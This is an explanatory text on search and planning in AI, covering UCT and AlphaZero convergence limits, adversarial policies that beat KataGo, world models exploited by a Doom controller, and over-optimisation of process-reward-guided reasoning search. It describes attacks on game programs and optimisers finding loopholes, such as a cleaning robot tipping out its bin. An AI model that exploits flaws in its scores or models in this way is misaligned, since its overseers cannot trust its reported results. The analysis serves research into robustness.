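MuZero's search needed a good prior even when it had an exact model of the environment. Hamrick and colleagues replaced its tree search with breadth-first search, which ignores the policy's preferences and explores every move at one depth before going deeper. Performance collapsed, even with the real simulator in place of the learned model. In Sokoban, choosing whichever available action had the highest estimated value was much worse than following the policy without any search. Hamrick and colleagues suggest that the value estimates were least reliable for actions the policy rarely took, because the network had seen few examples of where those actions led. A strong prior can delay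 the discovery of a good move for 1,300 simulations, but it also keeps the search away from many moves whose values the network would overestimate.

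## Does tree search that knows the exact rules reach optimal play?

Board games are the most favourable case for search. The program can compute exactly what every move does, and the reward is the result of the game, so there is no proxy to exploit. Optimal play is also precisely defined. A move is optimal if it keeps the best result the player can force against any opponent.

### What the convergence theorem promises

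UCT (upper confidence bounds applied to trees) is an older relative of AlphaZero's PUCT rule. At each position it follows the move with the highest value of

average reward + √(2 log p / n)

where p is the number of simulations that have reached the position and n is the number that went on through the move. Kocsis and Szepesvári, in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning* (2006), showed that UCT is consistent if the problem has a finite horizon or discounts later rewards. This means that its estimates converge to the true values as the number of simulations grows without limit.

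The argument works backwards from the end of the game. A neglected move's bonus keeps growing, so the search visits every move infinitely often. At the last decision, the average rewards converge to the true ones, and nearly all simulations go to the best move. The averages one decision earlier then approach the best result available from there, and so on up to the root. Later theorists called the original proof incomplete because a move's rewards keep shifting while the choices below it are still changing.

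Similar reasoning applies to AlphaZero's rule in a finite game if every legal move has a prior above zero. Even a bad value network stops mattering in the limit, because the search uses its estimate only once per position, while exact results from finished games keep accumulating.

Like the Q-learning theorems, these results depend on trying everything infinitely often. Search tries moves in simulation, where a disastrous move does no harm, so Turner's point about self-destructive exploration doesn't apply, but the number of trials required is still a problem.

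### Twenty forks in a row

*Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2007) constructs a problem that UCT solves extremely slowly. Suppose a player can stop or continue at each of up to 20 forks. Stopping at the first fork gives a reward of 0.95, at the second 0.90, and so on down to 0 at the last. Continuing past all 20 gives a reward of 1. The best plan is to continue every time, but continuing looks worse than stopping until the search has reached the end.

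Orseau and Munos (2024), in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, corrected an error in the original proof and extended the result to AlphaZero's rule, with equal priors on both moves. The argument runs as follows:

1. Until a simulation reaches the end, the average reward for continuing past a fork is at least 0.05 below the reward for stopping there.
2. The search continues only when the exploration bonus makes up this difference. If the exploration constant times the prior is 2, sending k simulations past a fork takes roughly (k/40)² simulations at that fork.
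3. Sending a million simulations past a fork therefore takes about 625 million at that fork. These must all have come past the fork before it, which takes about 240 trillion there.
4. The same squaring happens at every earlier fork, back to the root.

Near the end of the chain the numbers are small and only double from one fork to the next, but once they reach the thousands, squaring dominates their growth. For a chain of D forks, the search needs at least 2^(2^m) simulations to reach the reward of 1, where m is D − 1 − 2 log₂(cD), rounded down, and c is the exploration constant times the prior. With 20 forks and c = 2, that is 2^256, or about 10^77. (The paper gives 2^2048 for this case, which doesn't follow from its formula.) UCT's bound grows even faster, as a tower of exponentials whose height increases with D. Trying every sequence of 20 two-way choices would take only about a million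 simulations.

A program can escape this trap fairly easily. Orseau and Munos point out that the bound no longer holds if the search never revisits an ending whose reward it already knows. A network that had learned to favour continuing would also reach the end quickly. *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012) objects that worst-case results like these don't explain why UCT succeeds in Go with a limited number of simulations. That is a fair reason not to treat the chain as a typical game, but the chain does show that a guarantee of convergence in the limit puts no useful bound on how long a search will take.

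Coquelin and Munos also designed a safer version of UCT with much larger bonuses near the root, whose worst case is only exponential in the depth. But it divides its simulations almost equally between the moves at the root for an exponentially long time, even if one of them is plainly bad. Ordinary UCT is fast because it spends few simulations on moves that look bad, which is also why it does poorly on the chain.

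### Thirty puzzles in one

Training could help search escape such traps by improving its priors and value estimates, but only if failed attempts contain useful information. Pinon, Delvenne and Jungers constructed problems where failed attempts contain almost none (*Counterexamples to RL approaches blending search and learning for problem-solving*, 2024).

Suppose one large problem combines 30 logic puzzles, each with 30 yes-or-no variables, and counts as solved only if all 30 puzzles are solved. In each puzzle, only one value of the first variable allows a solution, and the learner starts with no idea which. The learner must set the first variable of every puzzle before setting any others.

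The learner has to make 30 correct guesses in a row. Even if it receives the true value of its position after a failed attempt, that value is zero whether one guess was wrong or 29 were, so each failure rules out only one of the 2^30 combinations. Pinon and colleagues prove that the expected number of attempts is at least 2^29, or about 537 million. If the learner got the same feedback on each puzzle separately, it would need at most two tries to find each first value.

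The theorem covers a simplified algorithm, which starts with a set of possible value functions and discards those that conflict with what it observes. Pinon and colleagues believe the problem extends to AlphaZero but don't prove it. They note that modern logic solvers avoid the problem by exploiting the fact that the puzzles are separate. The difficulty is the same as in the earlier example of six choices without partial credit.

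### Trained programs against perfect solvers

Researchers need games with known optimal moves to measure how far real programs fall short, because constructed problems can't show this. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) explains that endgame tables give perfect play in chess, but only for positions with a few pieces. Smaller games have exact solvers for every position.

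Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, trained AlphaZero-style programs on Connect Four and on Chomp, a game where players take turns biting pieces off a rectangular bar and whoever takes the poisoned corner loses. They also trained a version with an extra loss term that favoured a solver's best moves. Both versions used the same amount of search. The table shows how often their moves in 60 games of self-play matched one of the solver's best moves.

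| Game | Standard training | Solver's moves added to training |
|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 78.5% | 84.9% |
| Chomp, 9×10 | 60.9% | 94.8% |
| Chomp, 10×11 | 47.4% | 100% |

With standard training, the program made mistakes in every game, and the first usually came within the first two moves. In one Connect Four game, it opened in the wrong column and turned a winning position into a losing one. The Connect Four figures may overstate the problem, because the solver ranks faster wins higher and so can count a slower winning move as a mistake.

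The training runs were small, with 7,000 games for Chomp and 14,000 for Connect Four, compared with 4.9 million for AlphaGo Zero. Kong and colleagues also didn't vary the amount of search, so we can't tell how many mistakes a longer search would have corrected. But because the search budget was the same in both columns, the improvement must come from the network. Even the program with a perfect record in 10×11 Chomp chose a best move in only 29 of 35 randomly generated positions, which suggests that it had learned more about the positions that came up in its own games than about the game as a whole.

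Self-play can also teach a program that a lost position is good. In the Connect Four games with standard training, a player in a theoretically lost position still won 14.4% of the time, because the opponent missed the winning reply. The position was then recorded as a win in the training data.

Search can compensate for a weak network in a simple enough game. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) describes matches between AlphaZero and a perfect opponent in a game that ends in a draw when both sides play optimally. AlphaZero achieved optimal results with search, but did considerably worse when it sampled moves from its network alone.

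In chess, even a very long search can miss a win. *Chess AI* (2021) reports that Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, failed to find a forced checkmate in a puzzle after searching 60 million positions, 92.5% of which followed from a single move. *Impartial Games* (Zhou and Riis, 2022) traces some of the same program's misses to positions where the winning move depends on parity, such as whether an odd or even number of moves remains. Such patterns are hard for neural networks to learn.

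### An opponent trained to beat KataGo

Nobody has a perfect solver for full-size Go, but researchers can look for an opponent that beats a strong program. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, found such an opponent for KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, which uses AlphaZero-style search and training.

An adversary trained by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo, learning only from its own moves. Its tree search queried KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but it had no access to the network's weights. Training began against early versions of KataGo without search, then moved to stronger versions and finally to the strongest network with up to 131,072 simulations per move.

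The first adversary got KataGo's network to pass too early, and a simple rule about when to pass prevented this. Wang and colleagues then trained a second adversary against KataGo with this rule in place. The training used about 14% as much computation as KataGo's. The second adversary won by a different method, which also worked when KataGo played without the rule. The table shows its results against the original KataGo.

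| KataGo's simulations per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None (network alone) | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already superhuman with 128 simulations per move. Running ten million simulations takes more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

The adversary beats KataGo even though it plays Go badly enough to lose to human amateurs. It sets up a small group of stones, lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones, and then slowly encloses the ring from outside. KataGo could save the ring with moves that a beginner might find, but it usually puts its chance of winning above 99% until just before the adversary captures the ring. KataGo's developer, David Wu, suggested that such programs struggle to judge whether ring-shaped groups are safe, and that these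 groups are normally very rare.

One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the trick from the game records and won 14 of 15 games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. They also beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each used 100,000 simulations per move.

### What more search repaired

Wang and colleagues took ten positions in which KataGo, with 1,600 simulations, had missed its last chance to win against an earlier version of the adversary. When they let it search for longer, it chose a winning move in two of the ten with 5,000 simulations, five with 50,000, seven with 250,000 and eight with 500,000.

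More search helps when it reaches the capture, because the value of the position after the capture no longer depends on the network's evaluation of the ring. Before the capture, that evaluation is wrong in nearly every position, so averaging over positions can't cancel the error. The amount of search needed therefore depends on how many moves away the capture is.

The adversary's traps were also deeper in the games it won against stronger search. Against KataGo with 1,600 simulations, the capture came an average of 6.4 moves after the last chance to escape, compared with 8.4 moves against KataGo with 10 million. Even with a billion simulations, KataGo chose a losing move in all five positions tested from games it had lost with a million simulations per move.

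"Asymptotically optimal" therefore means only that unlimited search would correct every mistake. A user can't infer from it whether a thousand or a billion simulations will be enough to correct a particular mistake. Extra search did make KataGo harder to beat, since the adversary won less often as KataGo searched more. Part of that decline may be because the adversary predicted KataGo's moves from the network alone, and these predictions become less accurate as KataGo searches more.

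### Three defences

Since December 2022, KataGo's developers have started a small share of its training games from positions where the ring attack is under way. The original adversary then won almost no games, but after further training against the new networks, it won 47% of games against a May 2023 version that used 4,096 simulations and 17.5% when that version used 100,000.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later KataGo networks and two further defences. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board through small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They then trained new adversaries against each defended program.

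| Defended program | Attack | Simulations per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | New attack without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, from the last training adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, from a separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
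| After nine rounds | Same separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

Combining search with adversarial training made KataGo harder to attack. The separately trained adversary won almost no games when the defended program used 4,096 simulations, whereas the original KataGo was much easier to attack at that level. But the last training adversary still won 42% of games when the defended program used 65,536 simulations, even though that adversary had received only about a quarter of the computation that went into the defended program.

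Each round of defence worked well against the attack that KataGo had just trained on, but not against the next variation, even when a human could hardly distinguish the two. Because the transformer also lost to the ring attack, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself causes the weakness. A program that only plays copies of itself rarely faces an opponent that exploits its blind spots. Kong and colleagues' Connect Four programs have the same problem on a small scale when neither side evaluates a lost position correctly.

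### Superhuman but far from optimal

A program's rating measures its results against the opponents it has played, but optimal play must work against every possible opponent. When Go is scored with an extra half-point to rule out draws, one colour must have a forced win, so a perfect player who alternated colours would win at least half its games against anyone. KataGo beats the best humans, but it won fewer than 3% of its games against the ring adversary at 4,096 simulations, so the win rate it can guarantee is close to zero.

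Most games contain no such opponent, so KataGo's ordinary moves could still be very good. Its rating can't show how good, because there is no perfect player to compare it with. The same uncertainty applies to chess engines. *Diversifying AI* (2023) notes that the top engines get stronger every season, which suggests that earlier ones had room to improve. It also notes that modern engines still tend to blunder when they have little time to search.

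KataGo's training also shows that optimisation can miss a high reward. In about 57 million games of self-play with search, KataGo didn't find a strategy that beats the resulting network almost every time. The adversary found it in about a million games, using the same kind of search and training against a fixed opponent. KataGo missed the strategy despite having exact rules and an exact reward, because its training games so rarely led to the positions where the strategy works.

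## What goes wrong when an agent plans inside a learned model of its world?

KataGo can compute exactly what each move does to the board. A robot can't do this for its surroundings, and neither can a program that sees only the screen of a video game. Developers can instead train a network, called a world model, to predict what follows each action. The agent can then search those predictions for a good next action, as MuZero does, or learn a whole policy by practising inside the model. Both approaches optimise predicted reward, so they depend on how accurate the predictions are.

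### Two errors on a map

Suppose a delivery robot plans the shortest route on a learned map with two errors. The map shows a gap where there is a wall, and a wall where there is a gap. A robot that wandered at random would rarely meet either. But a planner sends the robot to the false gap whenever it appears to shorten the trip, so a tiny error can ruin many trips. The false wall makes the robot take a longer route, and because the robot never goes near it, nobody notices the mistake.

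Heading for the false gap is an example of model exploitation. *RENEW* (2026) describes this as a policy discovering transitions that the model misestimates, which earn high returns in the model but not in the real environment. The plan with the highest predicted return is more likely than other plans to have an error in its favour, as with best-of-n selection on a noisy score.

### How one-step errors add up

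Small errors matter more in longer plans. If a model predicts each step correctly 99% of the time and never recovers from a mistake, about 90% of its 10-step predictions are right, but only 37% of its 100-step predictions.

A standard result called the simulation lemma limits how wrong the predicted reward can be. Jiang (2024), in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, gives it in this form:

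|J(π) − Ĵ(π)| ≤ V / (1 − γ) × E[ ‖P̂ − P‖₁ ]

J(π) is the average total reward that policy π earns in the real environment, and Ĵ(π) is the total that the model predicts. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward t steps away by γ^t, so roughly the next 1/(1 − γ) steps matter. This number is called the effective horizon. V is the largest possible total reward. The last part is the total difference between the model's probabilities for the next state, P̂, and the true ones, P, averaged over the situations that π meets in the real environment. The terms are multiplied because a wrong prediction at one step can change the total reward by at most about V, and this can happen at about 1/(1 − γ) steps.

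For example, suppose rewards are at most 1 per step and the model puts 0.1% of its probability on the wrong next states, so its probabilities differ from the true ones by a total of 0.002. With an effective horizon of 10, the predicted return can be off by at most 0.2 out of a possible 10, or 2%. With a horizon of 100, it can be off by up to 20 out of 100, or 20%.

The lemma assumes that the model is accurate in the situations the policy reaches. But a planner searches for new policies, and a model trained on one policy's experience can be accurate on that experience and badly wrong about the situations a new policy reaches.

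Jiang argues that people blame the accumulation of errors too much. As a share of the largest possible total reward, the error grows only in proportion to the horizon, which is no worse than for most methods that learn without a model. The error at a single step is more likely to be the problem. Developers often train a model to minimise the distance between the predicted and the actual next state, such as the difference between two images. A predicted frame with the ball missing differs from the real one by only a few pixels, but it describes a completely different situation in the game. Minimising this distance works well if similar states have similar values, as in simple control problems. Otherwise, a small training error doesn't imply a small error in the lemma's sense.

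### Ranking two policies the wrong way round

A planner needs its model to rank policies correctly, even if the predicted total rewards are wrong. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it ranks one policy above another that does better in the real environment. The paper proves that practically every imperfect model is exploitable if the planner can make small continuous adjustments to its policy. The exceptions are models that rank all policies correctly or give them all the same value. The result holds even if the planner chooses only among nearly optimal policies.

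This sounds worse than it is, because the definition counts a reversal of any size, however harmless. The paper therefore also asks how far ahead an agent can plan before the model can prefer a policy by more than ε when that policy is really worse by more than ε. For rewards between 0 and 1, this can't happen if the effective horizon is shorter than

√(ε/δ)

where δ is the largest share of probability that the model misplaces in any situation. With δ = 0.001 and ε = 1, the limit is about 32 steps. A model ten times as accurate extends it only to 100. Developers can't usually measure δ, since it covers situations the agent has never met, so the formula is more useful for showing how quickly long plans become unsafe than for choosing a horizon.

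### Monsters that never fire

*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) gives the clearest early example of model exploitation. The agent had to survive in a room of the shooting game Doom while monsters on the far side threw fireballs. Its score was the number of time steps it stayed alive, up to 2,100 (about a minute).

The researchers recorded 10,000 games played at random. They trained one network to compress each frame into 64 numbers and another to predict the next frame's numbers and whether the agent would die. They then trained a controller with only 1,088 parameters entirely inside this model. An evolutionary algorithm tried many versions of the controller and moved towards those that survived longest. Finally, they put the controller in the real game.

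In early experiments, the controller found ways of moving that stopped the imagined monsters from firing during some games. When a fireball began to form, the controller moved in a way that made it vanish. These movements don't have the same effects in the actual game, Doom. The controller also received the prediction network's internal memory as an input, which made it easier to find movements that steered the predictions.

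To make the model harder to exploit, the researchers raised its temperature setting, which made its sampled predictions more random. The table shows the average and spread of scores for controllers trained at each temperature.

| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
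| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |

A random policy scored 210 in the real game, and the best entry on a public leaderboard scored 820.

At the lowest temperature, the controller reached 99% of the maximum score in the model but 9% in the real game, slightly worse than moving at random. The optimiser had almost reached the model's optimum, which was far from the game's. A high score in the model required no clever strategy, because at this temperature the model's monsters failed to fire whatever the controller did.

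Adding noise raised the best real score to 1,092, still only about half the maximum. Too much noise made the imagined game so hard that the controller learned less. The researchers had to test in the real game to find the best temperature, because choosing by scores in the model would have given them the worst one.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) classes this case as an exploit of the environment rather than of the reward. The reward was survival, exactly what the researchers wanted, but the model's predictions of what leads to survival were wrong. A perfect reward function therefore doesn't protect a planner with a faulty model.

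### What MuZero's model can't evaluate

MuZero's model learns to predict rewards, values and the search's choice of moves, because planning uses these. It isn't trained to predict what the screen will look like. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tests how well this works on two simple control tasks, Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, and on the Atari game Breakout.

MuZero's learned model predicted the rewards of MuZero's own behaviour accurately over a few steps, but less accurately over longer stretches. When the researchers used the model to evaluate every possible sequence of four actions (eight in Cart Pole), the errors were larger for sequences MuZero was less likely to choose. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training also gave badly wrong values for the better policies that the same agent learned later. If a model gives a low value to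 a better policy, searching the model for longer won't find that policy.

He et al. measured the effect of planning with a learned model by comparing MuZero's model with the true rules. They replaced MuZero's value estimates with random play inside each model they tested, so that only the quality of the model differed.

When the search gave every action the same prior, planning with MuZero's learned model worked to some extent in Cart Pole and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With MuZero's usual prior, planning improved on the policy in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, though far less than it did with the true rules. In Breakout, it never beat the policy alone. These tests understate what the complete system gains from search, because its value estimates help too.

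The prior helps partly by keeping the search close to familiar actions, where the model is most accurate. In experiments by Hamrick and colleagues, this also protected the search from unreliable value estimates. But staying close to familiar actions limits how far the search can improve on the existing policy.

*Demystifying MuZero Planning* (Guei, Ju and colleagues, 2024) tested whether more search makes up for an inaccurate model. In 9×9 Go and in Gomoku, a game of placing five stones in a row, MuZero kept getting stronger as the number of simulations grew. In the Atari game Pong, where it already played almost perfectly, its score stayed level. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, scores fell once the search used thousands of simulations per move.

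In Gomoku, MuZero's learned model led it to search some impossible positions, with a stone on an occupied point or play continuing after someone had won. In Go, the errors in the predicted values went in both directions, so averaging over many positions cancelled much of the error. Guei and colleagues note that UCT is still guaranteed to find the best move with unlimited search if the errors average out to zero. If the errors consistently favour the wrong move, UCT eventually settles on that move. The researchers suggest that accumulated errors also explain the decline in the two Atari games, though they didn't test this directly.

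### Looking ahead with unreliable values

Search can lower scores even when every predicted state is exactly right. Hallak, Dalal and colleagues (2021), in *Improve Agents without Retraining*, took agents already trained to play Atari games well and let them search an exact copy of the game. The search tried every sequence of up to four actions, added the rewards along the way to the agent's value estimate for the final state, and chose the first action of the best sequence.

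Planning this way made the agents worse in many games, sometimes no better than random play. Searching a single step ahead hurt performance most. In one Breakout position, the ball was falling and the agent correctly preferred to move left. It had moved left so often in such positions during training that it had little experience of what followed the other moves. It overestimated their value, so the search chose to move right. In Frostbite, the agent and its own one-step search chose the same action only 2% of the time.

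Frostbite has 18 actions, so there are 324 sequences of two actions. Of these, 18 begin with the agent's usual action and 306 with some other action. Suppose all the final states are equally good, and the errors in the value estimates are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 for the familiar states that follow the usual action and 2 for the unfamiliar states that follow the others. The highest estimate among the familiar states is then about 1.8 too high on average, while the highest among the unfamiliar ones is about 5.8 too high. The search will nearly always abandon the usual action, even though the alternatives are no better.

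Hallak and colleagues corrected this by subtracting the expected overestimate from the values of unfamiliar branches. They estimated the errors from how much an action's value changed after looking one step ahead. Scores then rose steadily with search depth, and a four-step search often more than doubled the original agent's score. Agents that used the search throughout training didn't need the correction, because their training included the states that the search led to.

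### What each remedy costs

Developers can plan over fewer steps, so that errors have less time to build up. A survey also called *World Models* (2026) describes this as a common approach. However, the planner then ignores distant rewards. With an effective horizon of 100 steps, a reward 100 steps away counts for 37% of its value, but with a horizon of 10 it counts for only 0.003%. A value estimate can stand in for the missing steps, but it adds its own errors.

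Another option is to train several models on the same data and distrust predictions where they disagree. As with ensembles of reward models, this misses errors that all the models share. Ha and Schmidhuber note that estimates of a model's uncertainty help but don't fully solve the problem.

A planner can also subtract a penalty for uncertainty, or treat uncertain steps as dead ends, as the MOReL method does. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* credits MOReL with strong guarantees on how far the resulting policy falls short of the optimum. On the robot's map, such a penalty would keep the robot away from a false gap it had never tried, but also from real gaps it had rarely used, even if the best route went through one of them.

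The most direct remedy is to collect fresh data from the real environment. After one failed trip, the robot can learn that the false gap isn't there. The false wall is harder to correct, because a robot whose model shows a wall there never goes to check, so the error can persist through any number of trips. Older algorithms such as R-Max solve this by treating unfamiliar actions as promising until the agent has tried them. This leads towards the true optimum, but it involves many real failures and again requires the learner to try everything.

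### Larger models since 2025

Developers now train agents inside large models that generate video. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes two such systems. Dreamer 4 (2025) trains an agent to play Minecraft inside a model learned mostly from existing recordings. World-VLA-Loop improves robot policies inside a model that predicts both the next frames and whether the robot succeeds. Its developers feed the improved policy's attempts back into the model, because a fixed model fails most often in situations that only the improved policy reaches.

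Larger models have made harder tasks trainable, but they haven't eliminated model exploitation, which the 2026 survey still calls a central concern. *RENEW* proposes using preference judgements to repair models that policies have exploited. Long plans also take a lot of compute in video models, since generating a single frame can take many passes through the network. A high score inside any of these models is still weak evidence that the policy will score well in the real environment, so developers have to test it there.

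Planning in a learned model can still find behaviour that policy gradients would miss. If the model had learned enough about bins and falling objects to predict the extra points, a planner could find the cleaning robot's loophole, tipping out its bin, before the robot had ever tried it. But the model must accurately predict the results of behaviour unlike anything in its training data, which is where MuZero's model did worst. With a poor model, the planner may overlook the real loophole and pursue one that exists only in the model's predictions.

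## Does searching over steps of reasoning optimise harder than selecting whole answers?

A language model that reasons in text can plan ahead without a world model. Each step it writes is added to the existing text, so a search can compute the resulting state exactly, as in chess. But it is hard to tell whether a half-finished answer is going well.

### Scoring half an answer

A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of an answer, whereas an outcome reward model scores only the finished answer. Developers first trained PRMs on steps that people had marked as correct or incorrect. Because marking steps by hand is expensive, later developers had a language model complete each partial answer several times and labelled the partial answer with the share of completions that were correct. If six of eight completions reach the right answer, the label is 0.75. A PRM trained this way works much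 like AlphaZero's value estimate.

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, describe the usual way to search with a PRM, called step-level beam search:

1. The language model writes several possible first steps, each typically a line or a paragraph.
2. The PRM scores them, and the search keeps the best few. These partial answers are the beam.
3. The model writes several continuations of each one, and the search again keeps the best few overall.
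4. This repeats until the answers are complete.

The beam width is the number of partial answers the search keeps after each round. The search discards the rest permanently, so unlike AlphaZero's tree search, it can't return to an option it rejected earlier.

### Twenty selections instead of one

Suppose every answer has 20 steps of similar length. Best-of-16 generates 16 full answers, or 320 steps. A step-level search with a beam width of one that samples 16 continuations at each step also generates 320 steps, but it selects 20 times instead of once.

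The KL divergence for a whole answer is the sum of the average divergences at its steps. Choosing the best of 16 continuations adds at most log 16 − 15/16 = 1.84 nats, so the total can reach

20 × 1.84 = 36.7 nats

compared with 1.84 for best-of-16. Best-of-n would need about 24 quadrillion full answers to be able to move that far. Beirami and colleagues extended their bound to this kind of block-by-block selection, and *CoDe* (2025) writes out the same formula for diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise in stages.

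Searching over steps also raises the limit on how much selection can increase the probability of any one response. Best-of-16 over whole answers can make an answer at most 16 times as probable. Picking the best of 16 candidates at each of 20 steps can make it up to 16^20, or about 10^24, times as probable. If the PRM scores every step of a bad answer highly, this limit gives almost no protection to a developer who relies on bad answers being rare.

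The search reaches its upper limit of 36.7 nats only if the 16 continuations at every step all differ and no two scores tie. If the next step is practically forced, such as copying out an equation, the candidates will be nearly identical and selection will add almost nothing to the total. The comparison also doesn't account for how much scoring each method needs, which is 320 partial answers for the search and 16 complete ones for best-of-n. The nats measure movement towards a high PRM score, which may not bring a high final reward.

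*Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) reports limits of a similar size from real text. Its method selects blocks of 16 tokens to raise whichever of several rewards is lowest. When the number of candidates per block rose from two to 16, the upper limit on the KL divergence rose from 2.9 to 27.7 nats, and the lowest reward rose from an average of 0.68 to 1.27.

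### When step-by-step selection should win, and when it shouldn't

Step-level search does best when an answer depends on many choices and the PRM scores the right option highest at each one. In the earlier example of six successive choices, each with a 10% chance of being right, best-of-16 gets all six right about once in 60,000 attempts. Using a perfect PRM to select from 16 continuations at every choice gets each choice right 81% of the time and all six right 29% of the time. With 44 continuations per choice, all six are right about 94% of the time.

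*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* states the general rule in terms of coverage. The number of samples needed when sampling whole answers depends on the ratio of an answer's probability under the target policy to its probability under the reference policy. When sampling step by step with exact values for partial answers, the number depends on the largest such ratio at any single step, multiplied by the number of steps. If the ratio is 2 at each of 20 steps, sampling whole answers takes on the order of a million samples, while sampling step by step takes a few dozen.

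But exact values don't guarantee the highest reward, because they usually describe the average result of continuing with the reference policy. Suppose the first step can be A, which always leads to a reward of 5, or B, which leads to 10 one time in ten and to 0 otherwise. The average for B is 1, so a step-level search picks A whenever it is available and earns 5. If the reference policy starts with A and B equally often, 5% of its complete answers earn 10, and best-of-16 returns one of them 56% of the time. In this case, selecting whole answers gets closer to the reward optimum, although it is allowed far fewer nats.

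### How many candidates a noisy score can handle

Real PRMs also make mistakes, and a wider search compares more candidates at each step, which makes it more likely to pick one that the PRM has overrated. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (Dalal, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) derives a limit on how many candidates are worth comparing.

In their model, one of n candidate steps is correct and the other n − 1 are equally bad. The correct step's true quality is higher by Δ. The PRM's score is the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ.

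Because of the optimizer's curse, the highest score among the wrong steps is inflated by about σ√(2 log(n − 1)) when n is large. The correct step has only one score, which is right on average. It therefore stays ahead of the best-scoring wrong step, on average, only if

Δ > σ √(2 log(n − 1))

Squaring both sides and solving for n gives

n < 1 + exp(Δ² / (2σ²))

If the gap is 2.33 times the noise, the exponent is 2.71 and the limit is about 16 candidates. The limit falls to two if the gap equals the noise, and rises to about 91 if the gap is three times the noise. A slightly more accurate PRM can therefore greatly extend the useful range of the search.

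The formula is a rough guide and doesn't mark the point where search starts to do harm. With a gap of 2.33 noise units and 16 candidates, the correct step still gets the highest score about 70% of the time, whereas a step picked at random would be correct 6% of the time. Within this model, choosing the highest score always beats choosing at random, because the correct step is more likely to come top than any particular wrong one. The model therefore doesn't support Dalal and colleagues' claim that search degrades performance beyond their limit, which they call conservative.

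The limit also depends on exactly one step being correct, no matter how many steps the search draws. If a fixed share of steps were correct, drawing more would keep helping, as in the earlier example of best-of-n with normal errors.

### The same search with two different scores

Dalal and colleagues tested their idea on 5,975 questions from ten subjects, including mathematics, medicine and logic. They guided the search with either a PRM or perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is according to the language model itself. Perplexity requires no extra training, and the search favoured low values. With a beam width of four, the search compared 16 candidates at each step. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly.

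| Model | Perplexity: no selection | Perplexity: width 4 | PRM: no selection | PRM: width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.3 | 71.4 | 71.7 | 75.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.7 | 54.3 | 59.2 | 65.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 42.4 | 38.5 | 42.3 | 51.2 |

Search helped all three models with the PRM. With perplexity, it did not help Qwen and seems to have hurt the other two, though the standard errors at width four were about three percentage points.

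The results clearly show that the choice of score matters, but they barely test the formula. Dalal and colleagues didn't measure the gap or the noise for either score, and they never searched wide enough to see the PRM stop helping. At width four, one run on one subject already took about a week on a single processor.

Random noise can't explain losses like those of Llama and Mistral, since in the model even a very noisy score does no worse than chance. A more likely explanation is that perplexity systematically gives better scores to some wrong steps, such as fluent statements of a common mistake. Dalal and colleagues looked at 25 biology questions that Mistral got right without selection and wrong with it, and found that the wrong answers consistently had better perplexity scores. This supports the explanation only weakly, because a search that selects by score will usually return high-scoring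 answers, right or wrong. The margins between scores are more useful, because a developer can check them without knowing any correct answers. In 44% of 2,770 selections, the top two candidates were less than 0.1 apart, and many such tiny margins suggest that the score can't support a wider search.

### One bad step is enough

*Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) studies how such mistakes accumulate over a long answer. It calls a partial answer viable if some continuation of it reaches the correct result. A search with a beam width of one fails as soon as it picks a partial answer that isn't viable. If this happens 5% of the time at each step, 36% of searches still have a viable partial answer after 20 steps.

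Sampling more candidates can either lower or raise this risk. If 10% of continuations are viable, a sample of 16 contains no viable ones about 19% of the time, while a sample of 64 almost always contains at least one. But the larger sample also contains about 58 bad continuations instead of 14, and any of them might get a mistakenly high score. A wider beam makes failure less likely, because several bad continuations must then outrank every viable one at the same step.

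The proof assumes that a PRM's scores stay equally reliable or become more reliable towards the end of an answer. The danger grows with depth because there are more chances to fail and because all later steps depend on the early choices, which the PRM judges least reliably.

This account probably exaggerates the risk for models that can correct themselves. A model that writes "that was wrong, so start again" can recover from almost any beginning, so almost every partial answer is viable by Joo and Klabjan's definition.

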